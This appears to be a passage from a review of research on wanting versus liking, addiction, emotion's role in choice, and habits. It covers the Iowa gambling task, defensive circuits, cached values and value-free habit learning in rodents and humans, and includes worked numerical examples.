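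The salt experiment is strong evidence against a purely cached Pavlovian system, but weak evidence that wanting and liking are separate, because salt appetite raises both, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In the 2013 experiment, over 80% of the rats showed pleasure reactions to the lever alone before they had tasted any salt in the new state.

### Drugs that people want more than they like

Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed their incentive-sensitisation theory of addiction in 1993. In *sensitisation*, the opposite of tolerance, a drug's effect grows with repeated use. They argue that in vulnerable people, repeated but intermittent drug use makes dopamine systems overreact to the drug and its cues, and that this can last for years. If dopamine produces wanting but not liking, these people will want the drug more even if the pleasure they get from it stays the same or declines. This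 would help explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

Zhang and colleagues' formula also predicts that, when κ rises, a cue just before the reward should gain more than an earlier one. Suppose one sound predicts a second sound, which comes just before sugar. The formula applies κ only to the immediate reward, which is 0 for the first sound. If sugar is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, the two sounds start with values of 9 and 10, and raising κ to 3 leaves the first at 9 but increases the second to 30. In rats, neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, normally responded most to the first sound. After amphetamine or sensitisation, their responses shifted towards the second sound, while their response to sugar did not change.

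Some of the human evidence comes from Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine. Robinson and Berridge report that patients rate the taste of sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are apathetic about rewards. Up to 45% of patients on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, sometimes leading to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it remained high and stable. *Solving the Global Opioid Crisis* summarises a study of 749 people in which File and colleagues found a similar pattern across drugs and behaviours such as gambling and overeating.

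Critics dispute the roles of both dopamine and pleasure. George Koob and colleagues argue that people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and other distress. Robinson and Berridge agree that this is often a motive, but point out that many people relapse without being in distress. Other critics argue that addiction involves too little dopamine activity, since some brain scans show fewer dopamine receptors in people with addictions. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use may have caused the loss, and that a laboratory without drug cues can hide sensitisation. This reply could be used to dismiss almost any negative result, but it has some direct support. Studies found sensitised dopamine responses when cocaine users prepared the drug with their usual equipment, but not when the equipment was missing.

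Opioids are a harder case because some investigators deny that heroin raises dopamine or that opioid addiction depends on dopamine. Robinson and Berridge answer that opioids raise dopamine indirectly, by quieting cells that restrain dopamine neurons, though they acknowledge that the effect may vary between opioids. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026) expands the theory to include changes in other brain signals, such as stronger input from the cortex, so it no longer depends on dopamine release alone.

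Other critics argue that drug use is a choice and never truly compulsive. Robinson and Berridge accept that people can often resist, but they think people will eventually give in to a strong enough urge. Someone with a 99% chance of resisting each temptation has only about a 37% chance of resisting a hundred in a row, if the chances are independent.

In Robinson and Berridge's theory, wanting grows more than liking as addiction develops, but liking need not fall. One critic objected that people with addictions often enjoy their drugs as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge reply that this fits the theory as long as wanting has risen more, and they accept some blame for the confusion because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline. Evidence that liking usually rises in step with wanting as addiction develops would count against the theory.

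### Whether taste reactions measure pleasure

Much of the animal evidence depends on facial reactions to tastes. These reactions must reflect some evaluation of the taste and are not just reflexes to particular chemicals, because the same taste can produce opposite reactions. Rats with enough sodium showed disgust reactions to a salt solution, while rats lacking sodium showed pleasure reactions to the same solution. Illness also turned rats' reactions to a sweet taste from positive to negative.

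That evaluation might be only a readiness to swallow what is already in the mouth. The dopamine-depleted rats don't rule this out, since an animal could accept food in its mouth without seeking any. Berridge and Robinson defend the measure at length, but they also hold that reward processes need not be conscious, so even on their view a rat that licks its lips may feel nothing. The reactions also measure liking only for tastes, not for other rewards such as gambling wins. For addiction in people, the evidence on liking comes mostly from what they report.

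### When reports of wanting and liking agree

People's ratings of wanting and liking usually rise and fall together. *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* (2024) compared ratings of sexual material by people with and without compulsive sexual behaviour. Both groups rated more explicit material higher on both wanting and liking.

Berridge's theory allows wanting and liking to rise and fall together across many stimuli, because the two processes normally favour the same things. They can still diverge when something disturbs one of them. In the same study, the compulsive group reported more wanting than the comparison group but no more liking. The researchers had expected the extra wanting to grow as the material became more explicit, but it did not.

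Asking people what they want may also miss wanting in Berridge's sense. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons gave them nothing and that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. A critic could fairly complain that the theory's supporters cite people's reports when they show wanting and liking diverging, but distrust them when they show the two agreeing. This complaint applies less to studies that also measure dopamine. Some Parkinson's patients crave and take far more than their prescribed dose of L-Dopa, a drug the brain turns into dopamine. Among these patients, the amount of dopamine that L-Dopa released was related to how compulsively they said they wanted the drug, but not to how much they said they liked it.

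## Emotions as guides to action

Emotion includes more than craving and pleasure. When another car cuts in front of a driver, she judges that someone has wronged her, her heart speeds up, she has an urge to honk, and she feels furious. Many psychologists define an *emotion* as an episode with four components: an *appraisal* of how an event bears on the person's goals, a change in the body, a readiness to act in a certain way, and a feeling. Moors, Boddez and De Houwer (2017) point out in *The power of goal-directed processes in the causation of emotional and other actions* that, on this definition, the urge to honk is part of the anger rather than an effect of it, so some other process has to explain the urge.

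A *mood* usually lasts longer than an emotion and has no particular object. Someone can be irritable all day without being angry at anyone. *Affect*, in its narrow sense, is how good or bad a person feels, so it is not enough to tell fear from anger, which are both unpleasant but prompt different actions. Emotion also covers more than wanting, since a person can be afraid without expecting any reward.

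*The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior* also distinguishes expected emotions from immediate ones. If an investor considers how disappointed she would be if her shares fell, that disappointment is an expected emotion, and model-based evaluation can handle it like any other foreseen outcome. Her nervousness while she decides is an immediate emotion, and theorists disagree about what it contributes. It might mark some options as bad, switch her into a mode of behaviour that suits the situation, or be part of an ordinary goal-directed choice with unusually high stakes.

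### Bodily signals that mark options

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that bodily states help people choose. In his account, when an option turns out badly, the brain stores a link between the situation and the bodily state that followed. A similar situation later revives that state and biases the person against the option. Damasio called these signals *somatic markers* and thought the brain learns them in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, near the midline. People with damage there keep average intelligence and memory but make poor decisions in daily life, according to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*.

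Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed the Iowa gambling task to reproduce this problem in the laboratory. A player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a loss. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the payoffs, which for the first ten cards of each deck come to:

| Deck | Gain per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
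|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B. The experimenters also measured sweating through the skin's electrical conductance. Healthy players began to sweat before they drew from a risky deck. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* reports that the patients reacted to wins and losses but did not begin to sweat before risky draws.

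In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) reported that healthy players of a card gambling game chose well before they could explain which decks were better. They concluded that an unconscious bias guides people before conscious knowledge does, and that without this bias, knowledge may not be enough to produce good choices. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) repeated the task with more detailed questions. Their players reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it, and could do so earlier than the point at which Bechara's group had found a difference in sweating between bad and good decks. Conscious knowledge could therefore explain the good choices.

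In reply, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that the new study included no patients and no skin measurements, so it could not show whether these players' knowledge came before their bodily signals. They also argued that emotion should matter when people don't act on what they know. That is a reasonable defence of the general hypothesis, but it makes the original result somewhat less compelling, since players who already know which decks are good don't need an unconscious signal to find them.

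A learner could even solve the task with a cached value and no bodily signal. With a learning rate of 0.2, the running estimate from the first section reaches about 83 for deck B after eight cards that each win $100. The ninth card wins $100 and loses $1,250, and the estimate drops to about −163, low enough to make the learner switch decks. Healthy players' sweating might accompany such a calculation without contributing to it.

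The patients may instead fail because they like risk, or because they cannot drop an early preference for decks A and B, which look best for the first few cards. The hypothesis is also hard to refute with bodily measurements alone. *Unconscious knowledge* describes an "as-if body loop", in which the brain simulates the bodily state without producing it, so a good choice without sweating would not count against somatic markers. The patients' behaviour is fairly good evidence that the ventromedial region matters for learning from mixed gains and losses, but much weaker evidence that this learning depends on signals from the body.

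### Responses that change as a threat gets closer

A somatic marker makes one option look worse. The psychologist Nico Frijda thought that emotions act more broadly, by creating a state of *action readiness* that prepares a person for a kind of action, such as attack or escape, and takes priority over whatever else she was doing. *The risks of unconcern* quotes a passage in which the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux lists the changes that a threat sets off: some responses gain priority, others stop, the body becomes aroused, attention narrows to what is relevant, and learning begins.

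Defence against predators is the best-studied example. In 1988 Michael Fanselow and Laurie Lester arranged defensive behaviour along a scale of *predatory imminence*, from complete safety to being eaten. *Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment* divides the scale into three phases. In the first, before an encounter, an animal leaves its shelter for a place that may be dangerous and becomes more vigilant. In the second, after an encounter, it has detected a predator. In the third, the predator is about to strike. An animal's response also depends on its surroundings. *Human threat circuits* notes that rats and mice faced with a close predator tend to run if they have an escape route and freeze if they don't. In *Anxiety, fear, panic*, Hoffman, Trott and colleagues (2022) apply the same scale to these three states.

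In 2007 Dean Mobbs and colleagues tested whether people's brains show a similar progression. Participants steered through a two-dimensional maze on a screen while a virtual predator chased them, and they could receive a painful shock if it caught them. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* summarises the results. While participants were evading the predator successfully, they reported little distress and their ventromedial prefrontal cortex was active. As the predator closed in, prefrontal activity fell and activity rose in the periaqueductal grey, a brainstem region that helps produce freezing and flight. In a follow-up, people made more steering errors when harm was imminent, and the predator caught them as a result.

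The errors resemble the pigeon's self-defeating pecks. A mode of behaviour that evolved for real predators may have interfered with working a control in a scanner. But a close predator also leaves less time and space to steer, which would cause errors even in people who weren't frightened. The scans show which regions were more active, but not which were necessary.

*The ecology of human fear* (Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues, 2015) extends the scale further back, to the time before any threat exists, when people imagine possible encounters, choose actions to prevent them and build safe places to live. These are clear cases of goal-directed planning, so if the whole scale belongs to fear, fear can't be a single way of selecting actions.

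### Defending oneself and feeling afraid

Researchers long described the amygdala and its connections as the brain's "fear system". According to *Understanding Emotions*, LeDoux, whose experiments helped popularise the phrase, now thinks it was a mistake because "fear" properly means a conscious feeling. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) argues that people inherited a defensive survival circuit from their ancestors. This circuit detects threats and triggers behaviour and bodily changes that help the animal survive. He argues that cognitive circuits in the cortex produce the conscious feeling of fear.

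He and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine had presented this as a two-system framework in 2016. A later version, which *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State* summarises, explains how the feeling might arise. Someone who recognises a snake and understands that snakes can be dangerous is aware of danger, but she is afraid only once she also understands that the snake could harm *her*.

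LeDoux and Pine drew on two findings. People's bodies can react to threatening pictures shown too briefly to notice, even when they report no fear. People with amygdala damage can lose bodily reactions to threats and still report feeling afraid. Together these findings resemble a double dissociation between bodily reactions and felt fear. The first finding is less convincing than the second because a picture nobody notices is also a weak threat. A single fear circuit might need only slight activity to make the skin sweat but much more to produce a feeling.

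Others hold that one circuit produces both defensive behaviour and felt fear. *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”* recounts how Jaak Panksepp used evidence from the amygdala and periaqueductal grey of rats to argue that an inherited "emotion operating system" generates the behaviour, the bodily response and the experience of fear, in rats and humans alike. Fanselow and Zachary Pennington argued similarly, in a reply to LeDoux and Pine, that defensive behaviour and felt fear have a common source, and that spoken reports are an imperfect measure of it. The pursuit experiments give this view some support, since people's ratings of panic correlated strongly with activity in the periaqueductal grey.

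But that correlation is compatible with both views. LeDoux accepts that the defensive circuit contributes indirectly to the feeling, for example by arousing the body, so he too would expect panic to rise with the circuit's activity. The disagreement matters in practice because, if LeDoux is right, a drug that stops rats from freezing might make an anxious person less avoidant but leave her just as frightened.

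### Anger as a choice

In most appraisal theories, a particular pattern of appraisals produces a particular urge. A person who judges an event to be bad for her goals and hard to control will want to flee. Moors and colleagues point out that this process is still *stimulus-driven*, meaning that a stimulus activates a response without any representation of the outcome. The stimulus is just described more abstractly, as "bad for my goals and hard to control" rather than "snake". Such a process would produce an urge to flee even in someone with nowhere to go, and a separate act of self-control would have to correct the urge.

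Moors and colleagues propose that the first urge can itself be goal-directed. The angry driver would honk because she expects honking to achieve something she currently wants. Comparing one or two options may take very little time, despite the usual objection that deliberate evaluation is too slow. They also cite experiments in which hidden stimuli influenced people only if the stimuli were relevant to their goals, which suggests that a strong goal can partly make up for a lack of time or attention. They think that emotions are "hot" because the stakes are high, and that the decision process is the same as in calmer choices.

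Emotional behaviour may serve goals that an observer has missed, even though it often seems self-defeating. A man who shouts at his partner may damage the relationship but restore his self-esteem, which might matter more to him at that moment. Or he may see no better way to restore it. Laboratory studies have measured aggression by how much hot sauce people give an opponent, often without offering them anything else to do. Participants in such a study may give the sauce because they would rather do something than nothing.

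Some experiments support this view. Brian Parkinson found in 2001 that drivers' honking depends on what they expect it to communicate. *The role of stimulus-driven versus goal-directed processes in fight and flight tendencies* reports that people tended to fight or flee according to which action would benefit them, and to stay passive when neither would. Measurements from magnetic stimulation of the brain suggested that the tendency had formed within 450 milliseconds. The researchers call this timing tentative because it depended on how they matched participants' hands to the two responses. Even if it holds, a stimulus-driven urge could have arisen and faded before then.

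Moors and colleagues acknowledge that the theory still needs tests showing that goals determine the first urge rather than merely correct it. They also cite the Iowa task as evidence that people can weigh options unconsciously, but Maia and McClelland dispute that finding. An inventive theorist can find a hidden goal behind any action, so the theory is testable only if researchers name the goal beforehand and check whether devaluing it weakens the urge.

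### Hot states and cool predictions

Theories of self-control often distinguish a hot system from a cool one. Metcalfe and Mischel (1999), in *A hot/cool-system analysis of delay of gratification*, describe the cool "know" system as slow, flexible and strategic, and the hot "go" system as impulsive and initially controlled by innate triggers. The hot system covers both fears and passions, so it includes much of what other theories divide among Pavlovian responses, wanting and emotion.

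Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, bases his account on states rather than systems. He calls these states *visceral factors*, and they include hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, drug craving, moods and emotions. Each feels good or bad in itself, usually bad, and changes how much a person values other things. He writes the value of consuming something as v(x, a, t), where x is the thing, a is the strength of the visceral factor and t is the delay. When a is low, people cope sensibly, as when a slightly sleepy person goes home early. At high levels, relieving the state crowds out almost every other goal.

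He also proposes that if a rises by the same amount now and later, immediate consumption gains more value than delayed consumption. Someone who is indifferent between a sandwich now and a better meal tomorrow would take the sandwich if she were hungrier on both days. Standard theories of impatience explain such choices by delay alone, so they don't explain why the smell of baking makes people impulsive.

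Walter Mischel's experiments with children help separate the two explanations. A child could ring a bell at any time and get a small treat, or wait for the experimenter to return and get a better one. Children found it harder to wait when they could see either treat. If they were comparing a small reward now with a better one later, seeing the better one should have helped. A photograph of the delayed treat did help, and so did thinking of chocolate bars as little brown logs. Loewenstein infers that the real treats made the children hungrier, while the photograph reminded them of the benefit of waiting without making them hungrier.

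People also seem to give too little weight to states they are not in. In a 1984 study that Loewenstein describes, most pregnant women said they wanted to give birth without anaesthesia, and most reversed their decision after labour began. Women who had given birth before changed their minds too, so ignorance of the pain does not explain the result. Nobody did so before labour, which is hard to explain if preferences shift simply because an event is getting closer.

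Giving a future state little weight is different from failing to predict its effects. Someone who puts her alarm clock across the room predicts well how she will act when sleepy, but cares little about how comfortable she will be then. The childbirth study does not clearly separate the two. Better evidence of misprediction comes from people who heard the results of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which most participants followed orders to give someone what they believed were powerful electric shocks. Most of the listeners thought they would have refused. If they resembled Milgram's participants, many of them were wrong, although social pressure is less clearly a visceral factor than pain or hunger.

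People may have trouble anticipating feelings partly because some feelings are hard to recall. In a 1993 study by Stephen Morley, 59% of people could recall something of how a past pain had felt, 41% could recall nothing of the sensation, and none felt the pain again. Anger at an insult is easier to revive because a person can picture the event. Loewenstein therefore expects people to be especially bad at anticipating moods such as sadness, which have no obvious object to imagine.

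### Fear of a floor that is known to be safe

A visitor to a tall tower may watch a crowd walk across a glass floor and sincerely say that it is safe, yet be too frightened to step onto it. Philosophers call an emotion *recalcitrant* when it persists despite the person's contrary belief. Phobias are similar. Loewenstein notes that people with phobias typically know that what they fear is harmless, but that their fear keeps them from acting on this knowledge.

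It can be reasonable for her to stay off the glass. If the view is worth 1 to her and a fatal fall is worth −1,000,000, then any chance of breakage above one in a million is enough to keep her off. To test whether she is responding to the risk, someone could lay an opaque carpet over the glass. She would know that the carpet had not changed the floor's strength. If she then walked across calmly, she must have been frightened by the sight of the drop rather than by her estimate of the danger.

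This fear is more plausibly an innate response to the sight of a drop than the product of somatic markers, since she may never have had a bad fall. *Wired to Connect* quotes LeDoux's description of a fast route to the amygdala that bypasses the cortex and carries only a crude picture of the stimulus. This route could explain a flinch, but not a fear that lasts ten minutes, because by then her cortex has had time to identify the floor. Imagination may keep the fear going, since she can vividly picture falling without believing that she will fall. Loewenstein argues that immediate emotions depend on how vividly a person pictures an event as well as on how likely she thinks it is. He notes that people buy more earthquake insurance after an earthquake, when the danger may be at its lowest.

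The goal-directed view may well explain why she stays off the glass, since feeling terrified is unpleasant and she has reason to avoid it. A large enough payment might get her across. But the view doesn't explain why she feels terror, because being calm would serve every goal she has and she can't choose to be calm.

### Whether emotion is a system

Her refusal and her fear seem to need different explanations, so emotion as a whole is unlikely to be one system with its own rule for selecting actions, though some parts of it may be. Defensive circuits can apparently produce freezing or flight without a plan, and these responses belong with the Pavlovian ones. There may be several such circuits, since *Human threat circuits* found different patterns of activity in the amygdala and hypothalamus for threats of pain, of an aggressive person and of a predator. But one system handling different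 information could also produce different patterns, so the scans don't show how many circuits there are.

Much of the rest of emotion's influence on action seems to come from changing how the other systems work. *Neural Bases of Affect-Based Impulsivity* proposes that an emotion first shifts a person's goals and narrows the set of actions she considers, and that she then chooses among them through habitual or goal-directed control. Its example is Ada, who was planning to watch television until an argument left her ashamed. She now mainly wants the shame to stop. When a walk fails to help, she considers having a drink, calming herself some other way, or going home to work through the argument. If she has often drunk to escape shame, she may choose out of habit. If she thinks about what each option would lead to, her choice is goal-directed, although she might never have considered these options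 without the shame.

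## Habits in animals and what a habit stores

If Ada drinks out of habit, shame prompts her to drink because she has drunk when ashamed many times before, and it would do so even on an evening when drinking could not help. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson turned this idea into two criteria, which devaluation and contingency degradation test. A goal-directed action depends on the outcome's current value and on the relation between the action and the outcome, while a habit depends on neither.

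The criteria leave out much of what people usually mean by "habit". Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, list other typical features, such as speed, consistency and resistance to distraction. An action can have all of these and still be goal-directed. A skilled typist types quickly without thinking about the keys, but she would stop at once if she learned that nobody wanted the letter.

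Dickinson's criteria define a habit by the information that doesn't affect it, so they don't settle what it stores. A habit might store how much reward an action has brought in the past, or only how often the animal has performed it.

### Working for unwanted food

In the first half of the twentieth century, the dominant theories held that learning strengthens connections between stimuli and responses. Edward Tolman objected that a rat in a maze learns a map. Dolan and Dayan explain that mazes were poorly suited to settling the dispute because a rat might reach the food by Pavlovian approach, without knowing what its actions achieve. Later researchers therefore turned to arbitrary actions such as pressing a lever.

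In 1981 Christopher Adams and Dickinson reported that rats pressed a lever less after developing an aversion to the food it had delivered, even though no food arrived during the test. A pure stimulus-response theory cannot explain this, because it holds that food strengthens the connection between lever and pressing but that the animal stores nothing about the food itself. Spoiling the food later should therefore change nothing. The next year Adams found that extended training could make rats insensitive to this devaluation of the food. Daw's *Multiple decision making systems in the brain* presents the same pattern in data from a 2004 study by Peter Holland. After moderate training, animals that no longer wanted the food pressed less than animals that still wanted it, but this difference disappeared after extensive training.

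How quickly a habit forms depends on the reward schedule as well as the amount of training. On a *variable-ratio* schedule, the number of presses needed for a reward varies, and an animal that presses twice as fast earns about twice as much. On a *variable-interval* schedule, the first press after an unpredictable wait brings the reward, so pressing faster earns little extra. Miller and colleagues note that habits form much more quickly on interval schedules, where an animal has less experience of its effort making a difference.

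In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) used an interval schedule to produce both kinds of behaviour. Fixing a mouse's head in place would let researchers follow the same neurons under a microscope for days while a habit forms. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After similar early training, one group spent two days on a schedule with an average wait of 30 seconds, and the other spent seven days on it.

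Each mouse was tested on two days. Before one test, it had 45 minutes to drink as much as it liked of the flavour it had worked for. Before the other test, it had the other flavour, which would make it just as full without devaluing its usual reward. In each test, it had ten minutes with the lever but no drink. The mice with two days' training pressed less after drinking their own flavour. The mice with seven days' training pressed about as much on both days.

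Manusky and colleagues then reversed the relation between pressing and reward. The drink now arrived every 20 seconds without any pressing, and each press restarted the wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks. They still pressed more in a test the next day. Their behaviour was therefore habitual by both of Dickinson's criteria.

### Preventing habits and bringing them on early

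The striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that receives much of the brain's dopamine, seems to contain separate regions for habits and goal-directed actions. In 2004 Henry Yin and colleagues found that rats with damage to the dorsolateral part learned to press a lever normally but remained sensitive to devaluation after training that made other rats insensitive. In 2005 they found that damage to the dorsomedial part had the opposite effect, making rats insensitive even after moderate training.

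The similar double dissociation between the prelimbic and infralimbic cortex, described earlier, comes from a 2003 study by Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau. Prelimbic damage made rats ignore devaluation. Dolan and Dayan report that damage there disrupts goal-directed action only if it occurs before training, so the region seems necessary for learning how an action relates to its outcome, and less so for using that knowledge later. The prelimbic cortex connects with the dorsomedial striatum, as one would expect if they work together, but researchers know of no direct connection from the infralimbic cortex to the dorsolateral striatum.

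When damage occurs before training, it is hard to tell whether a habit normally erases an animal's knowledge of the outcome or only overrides it. Manusky and colleagues therefore let the dorsolateral striatum work normally during training and silenced it only for the tests. They used a virus to give neurons there an artificial receptor that quietened them when the mouse received a drug. Control mice received the same drug but a virus without the receptor, so the drug alone could not explain a difference between the groups.

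Overtrained control mice again ignored devaluation, but overtrained mice with a silenced dorsolateral striatum pressed less for the devalued flavour. They also pressed less when pressing delayed the drink. Silencing the region made no such difference to mice with only two days' training, which were already flexible.

The overtrained mice evidently still knew what the lever produced. This is evidence against a single process that gradually loses information about outcomes as an action becomes familiar. It also answers the worry about the original result that drinking beforehand might not have devalued the flavour for overtrained mice. But a single mechanism with adjustable flexibility is still possible, because activity in the dorsolateral striatum might reduce that flexibility.

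### A stored value

In the cached-value account, a habit stores an estimate of how rewarding an action has been. Suppose a rat's estimate for pressing a lever, Q, starts at 0, each press brings food worth 1, and the learning rate α is 0.1. After twenty presses, Q is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. An experimenter then pairs the food with illness, away from the lever, so the food is now worth −1 to the rat. A planner that expects pressing to produce this food will immediately value pressing at −1. The cached value stays at 0.88 because the rat has had no new experience with the lever.

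If the lever still delivers the food, the next press produces a prediction error of −1 − 0.88 = −1.88, and Q falls to 0.69. The following presses lower it to 0.52, 0.37, 0.23 and 0.11, and the sixth press takes it just below zero. A purely model-free rat would need six deliveries of a food it now finds disgusting before pressing had a negative value.

In the usual test, the lever delivers nothing, so Q moves towards 0 instead of −1 and is about 0.31 after ten presses. But Q would fall in the same way in a rat that still liked the food, since that rat gets nothing either. On the cached-value account, both rats should therefore slow down equally, which is what researchers find after overtraining.

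Stored values adapt even more slowly when an action leads to food through several steps. In an example from Daw, an animal chooses between two places, B and C. In B it can get an outcome worth 5 or one worth 0, and in C it can get 1 or 2. With enough experience, it stores a value of 5 for going to B and 2 for going to C. If the outcomes change to 1 and 0 in B and to 5 and 1 in C, a planner that knows this computes values of 1 and 5 and reverses its choice, but the stored values are still 5 and 2. Even after the animal discovers the better outcome in C, the stored value of going to C doesn't rise until the animal chooses C again.

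The cached-value account explains why a habit ignores devaluation, but not why moderately trained rats respond to it. A cached value does not reflect the food's current worth, whether the rat has been rewarded once or a thousand times. Explaining the overtraining effect therefore requires a goal-directed system that controls the action at first and is later replaced by the habit system. Theorists have proposed several accounts of when this happens.

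### A tendency to repeat

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, proposed that a habit contains no estimate of reward. Their model directly strengthens whatever action the animal has just taken in a situation. A simple version of the rule is

H ← H + α(a − H)

where H is the strength of the habit, and a is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for the alternatives. Habit strength grows quickly at first and then levels off. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, which uses the same kind of rule, notes that people's reports of how strong their habits are follow a similar curve.

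The rule for H is the rule for Q with the reward r replaced by the action a. H and Q are therefore equal as long as every press earns a reward of 1, and in the example both are 0.88 after twenty presses. If the food then goes bad and is worth −1, six more presses take Q below zero but raise H to about 0.94.

Such a system would be useless on its own, because it would repeat whatever it happened to do first. It becomes useful when a goal-directed system makes the good choice often enough for it to become the usual one. In a simulation by Miller and colleagues, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the reward rates switch after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon favours B, but the habit system continues to favour A until the simulated animal has been choosing B fairly consistently.

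*Habits without values* reports that the model reproduces insensitivity to devaluation and contingency degradation, and the effect of different reward schedules on how fast habits form. The model also explains why, in many experiments, people and animals tend to repeat their last choice whatever its result.

Miller and colleagues give two further reasons to separate habits from model-free learning. First, psychologists such as William James thought of habits as products of repetition long before anyone described them as stored values. Second, signals of model-free and model-based value appear in largely the same brain regions, most of which researchers associate with goal-directed behaviour. Miller and colleagues suggest that both kinds of value belong to the goal-directed system. The overlap is only moderate evidence for this, because different processes can share a region.

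*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* argues more directly that model-free learning cannot capture habits' independence from outcomes, because it depends on rewards. This doesn't seem to follow. Dickinson's criteria concern what an outcome is worth now, and a cached value, which depends on past rewards, is just as insensitive to that as H is.

On another view, a habit stores a series of actions. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, proposed that actions become linked into a sequence, which the goal-directed system can then select as a unit. A person might decide to drive home and then make every turn of the usual route without evaluating any of them. This view could explain some inflexible behaviour without a separate system competing for control, but it less obviously explains why a rat keeps pressing a single lever.

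### A dopamine signal that ignores reward

The term a − H in the value-free rule is large when an animal does something unusual for the situation and small when it does what it normally does. Theorists call this difference an *action prediction error*. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found a dopamine signal in mice that fits this description (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*).

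Thirsty mice poked their noses into a central port and heard a burst of tones. Mostly low tones meant that water was available on one side, and mostly high tones meant the other. The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose when the mice got water and dipped when they didn't, as a reward prediction error should. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording, and it barely responded to the result.

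The researchers ran several tests of whether this movement-related signal was a prediction error. The signal in the tail of the striatum shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in how fast or how sharply they turned could not explain the decrease. It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. It grew when an unfamiliar noise replaced the usual tones and the mouse made the familiar movement. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not change it significantly.

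They then used light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum as the mice chose. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make the choice paired with the stimulation. This bias did not appear on the stimulated trials themselves, so the dopamine seems to have affected learning and not the movement in progress. Releasing it when the mice learned the result of their choice had no effect. The mice also neither preferred nor avoided a place where they received the stimulation, so the dopamine was probably not acting as a reward.

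Greenstreet and colleagues also built a model with two learners, a value-based one driven by reward prediction errors and a value-free one driven by action prediction errors. The value-free learner could not learn the task alone, because it began by choosing at random and then reinforced its random choices. But the two together learned faster than the value-based learner alone. Consistent with the model, mice without a working tail of the striatum learned more slowly and never became as accurate. In normal mice, briefly inhibiting the tail had no significant effect early in training, but the effect grew steadily once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

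These results are strong evidence that repetition can strengthen an action independently of reward. They are weaker evidence about habits in Dickinson's sense, because the experiments did not test whether the mice would keep choosing a side after the water was devalued. The tail is also a different region from the dorsolateral striatum of the lesion studies, although dopamine responds to movement in both. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats such as puffs of air. Greenstreet and colleagues saw this in their own mice and suggest that separate groups of neurons may carry the movement and threat signals.

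### Mistakes that people repeat

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, looked for a similar process in people, using seven datasets from 594 participants. In most of the experiments, participants saw between two and six images in each block and learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each. The feedback was always accurate. People could remember what had worked for two images, but six were too many to hold in working memory, so they relied more on a slower kind of learning. Researchers had previously assumed that this slower process was model-free reinforcement learning.

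Each image had two wrong keys, and Collins examined which one people pressed when they made a mistake. Suppose each key starts with a strength of 1/3, α is 0.1, and a participant has pressed the same wrong key three times. If "incorrect" counts as a reward of 0, the cached value of that key falls to 0.24 while the untried wrong key stays at 0.33, so the participant's next mistake should more often be the untried key. Under the value-free rule, the three presses raise the key's strength to 0.51, so the same mistake becomes more likely.

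People avoided their earlier mistakes when a block had few images. In four of the five data sets that included six-image blocks, their mistakes in those blocks no longer seemed to depend on which responses had failed before. Late in learning, participants in two data sets tended to repeat whichever mistake they had made more often. Random responding is a poor explanation, because enough random responses to produce this pattern would have made people much less accurate overall.

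The best-fitting model had a slow process that responded to "incorrect" the same way as to "correct", by strengthening the key the person had just pressed. A slow process that simply ignored bad results was not enough. Even with six images, working memory still steered people away from some of their mistakes, so something had to be pulling them back towards those mistakes. A model of this type also fitted best in an experiment with unreliable feedback, where the 34 participants had more reason to average their results over time.

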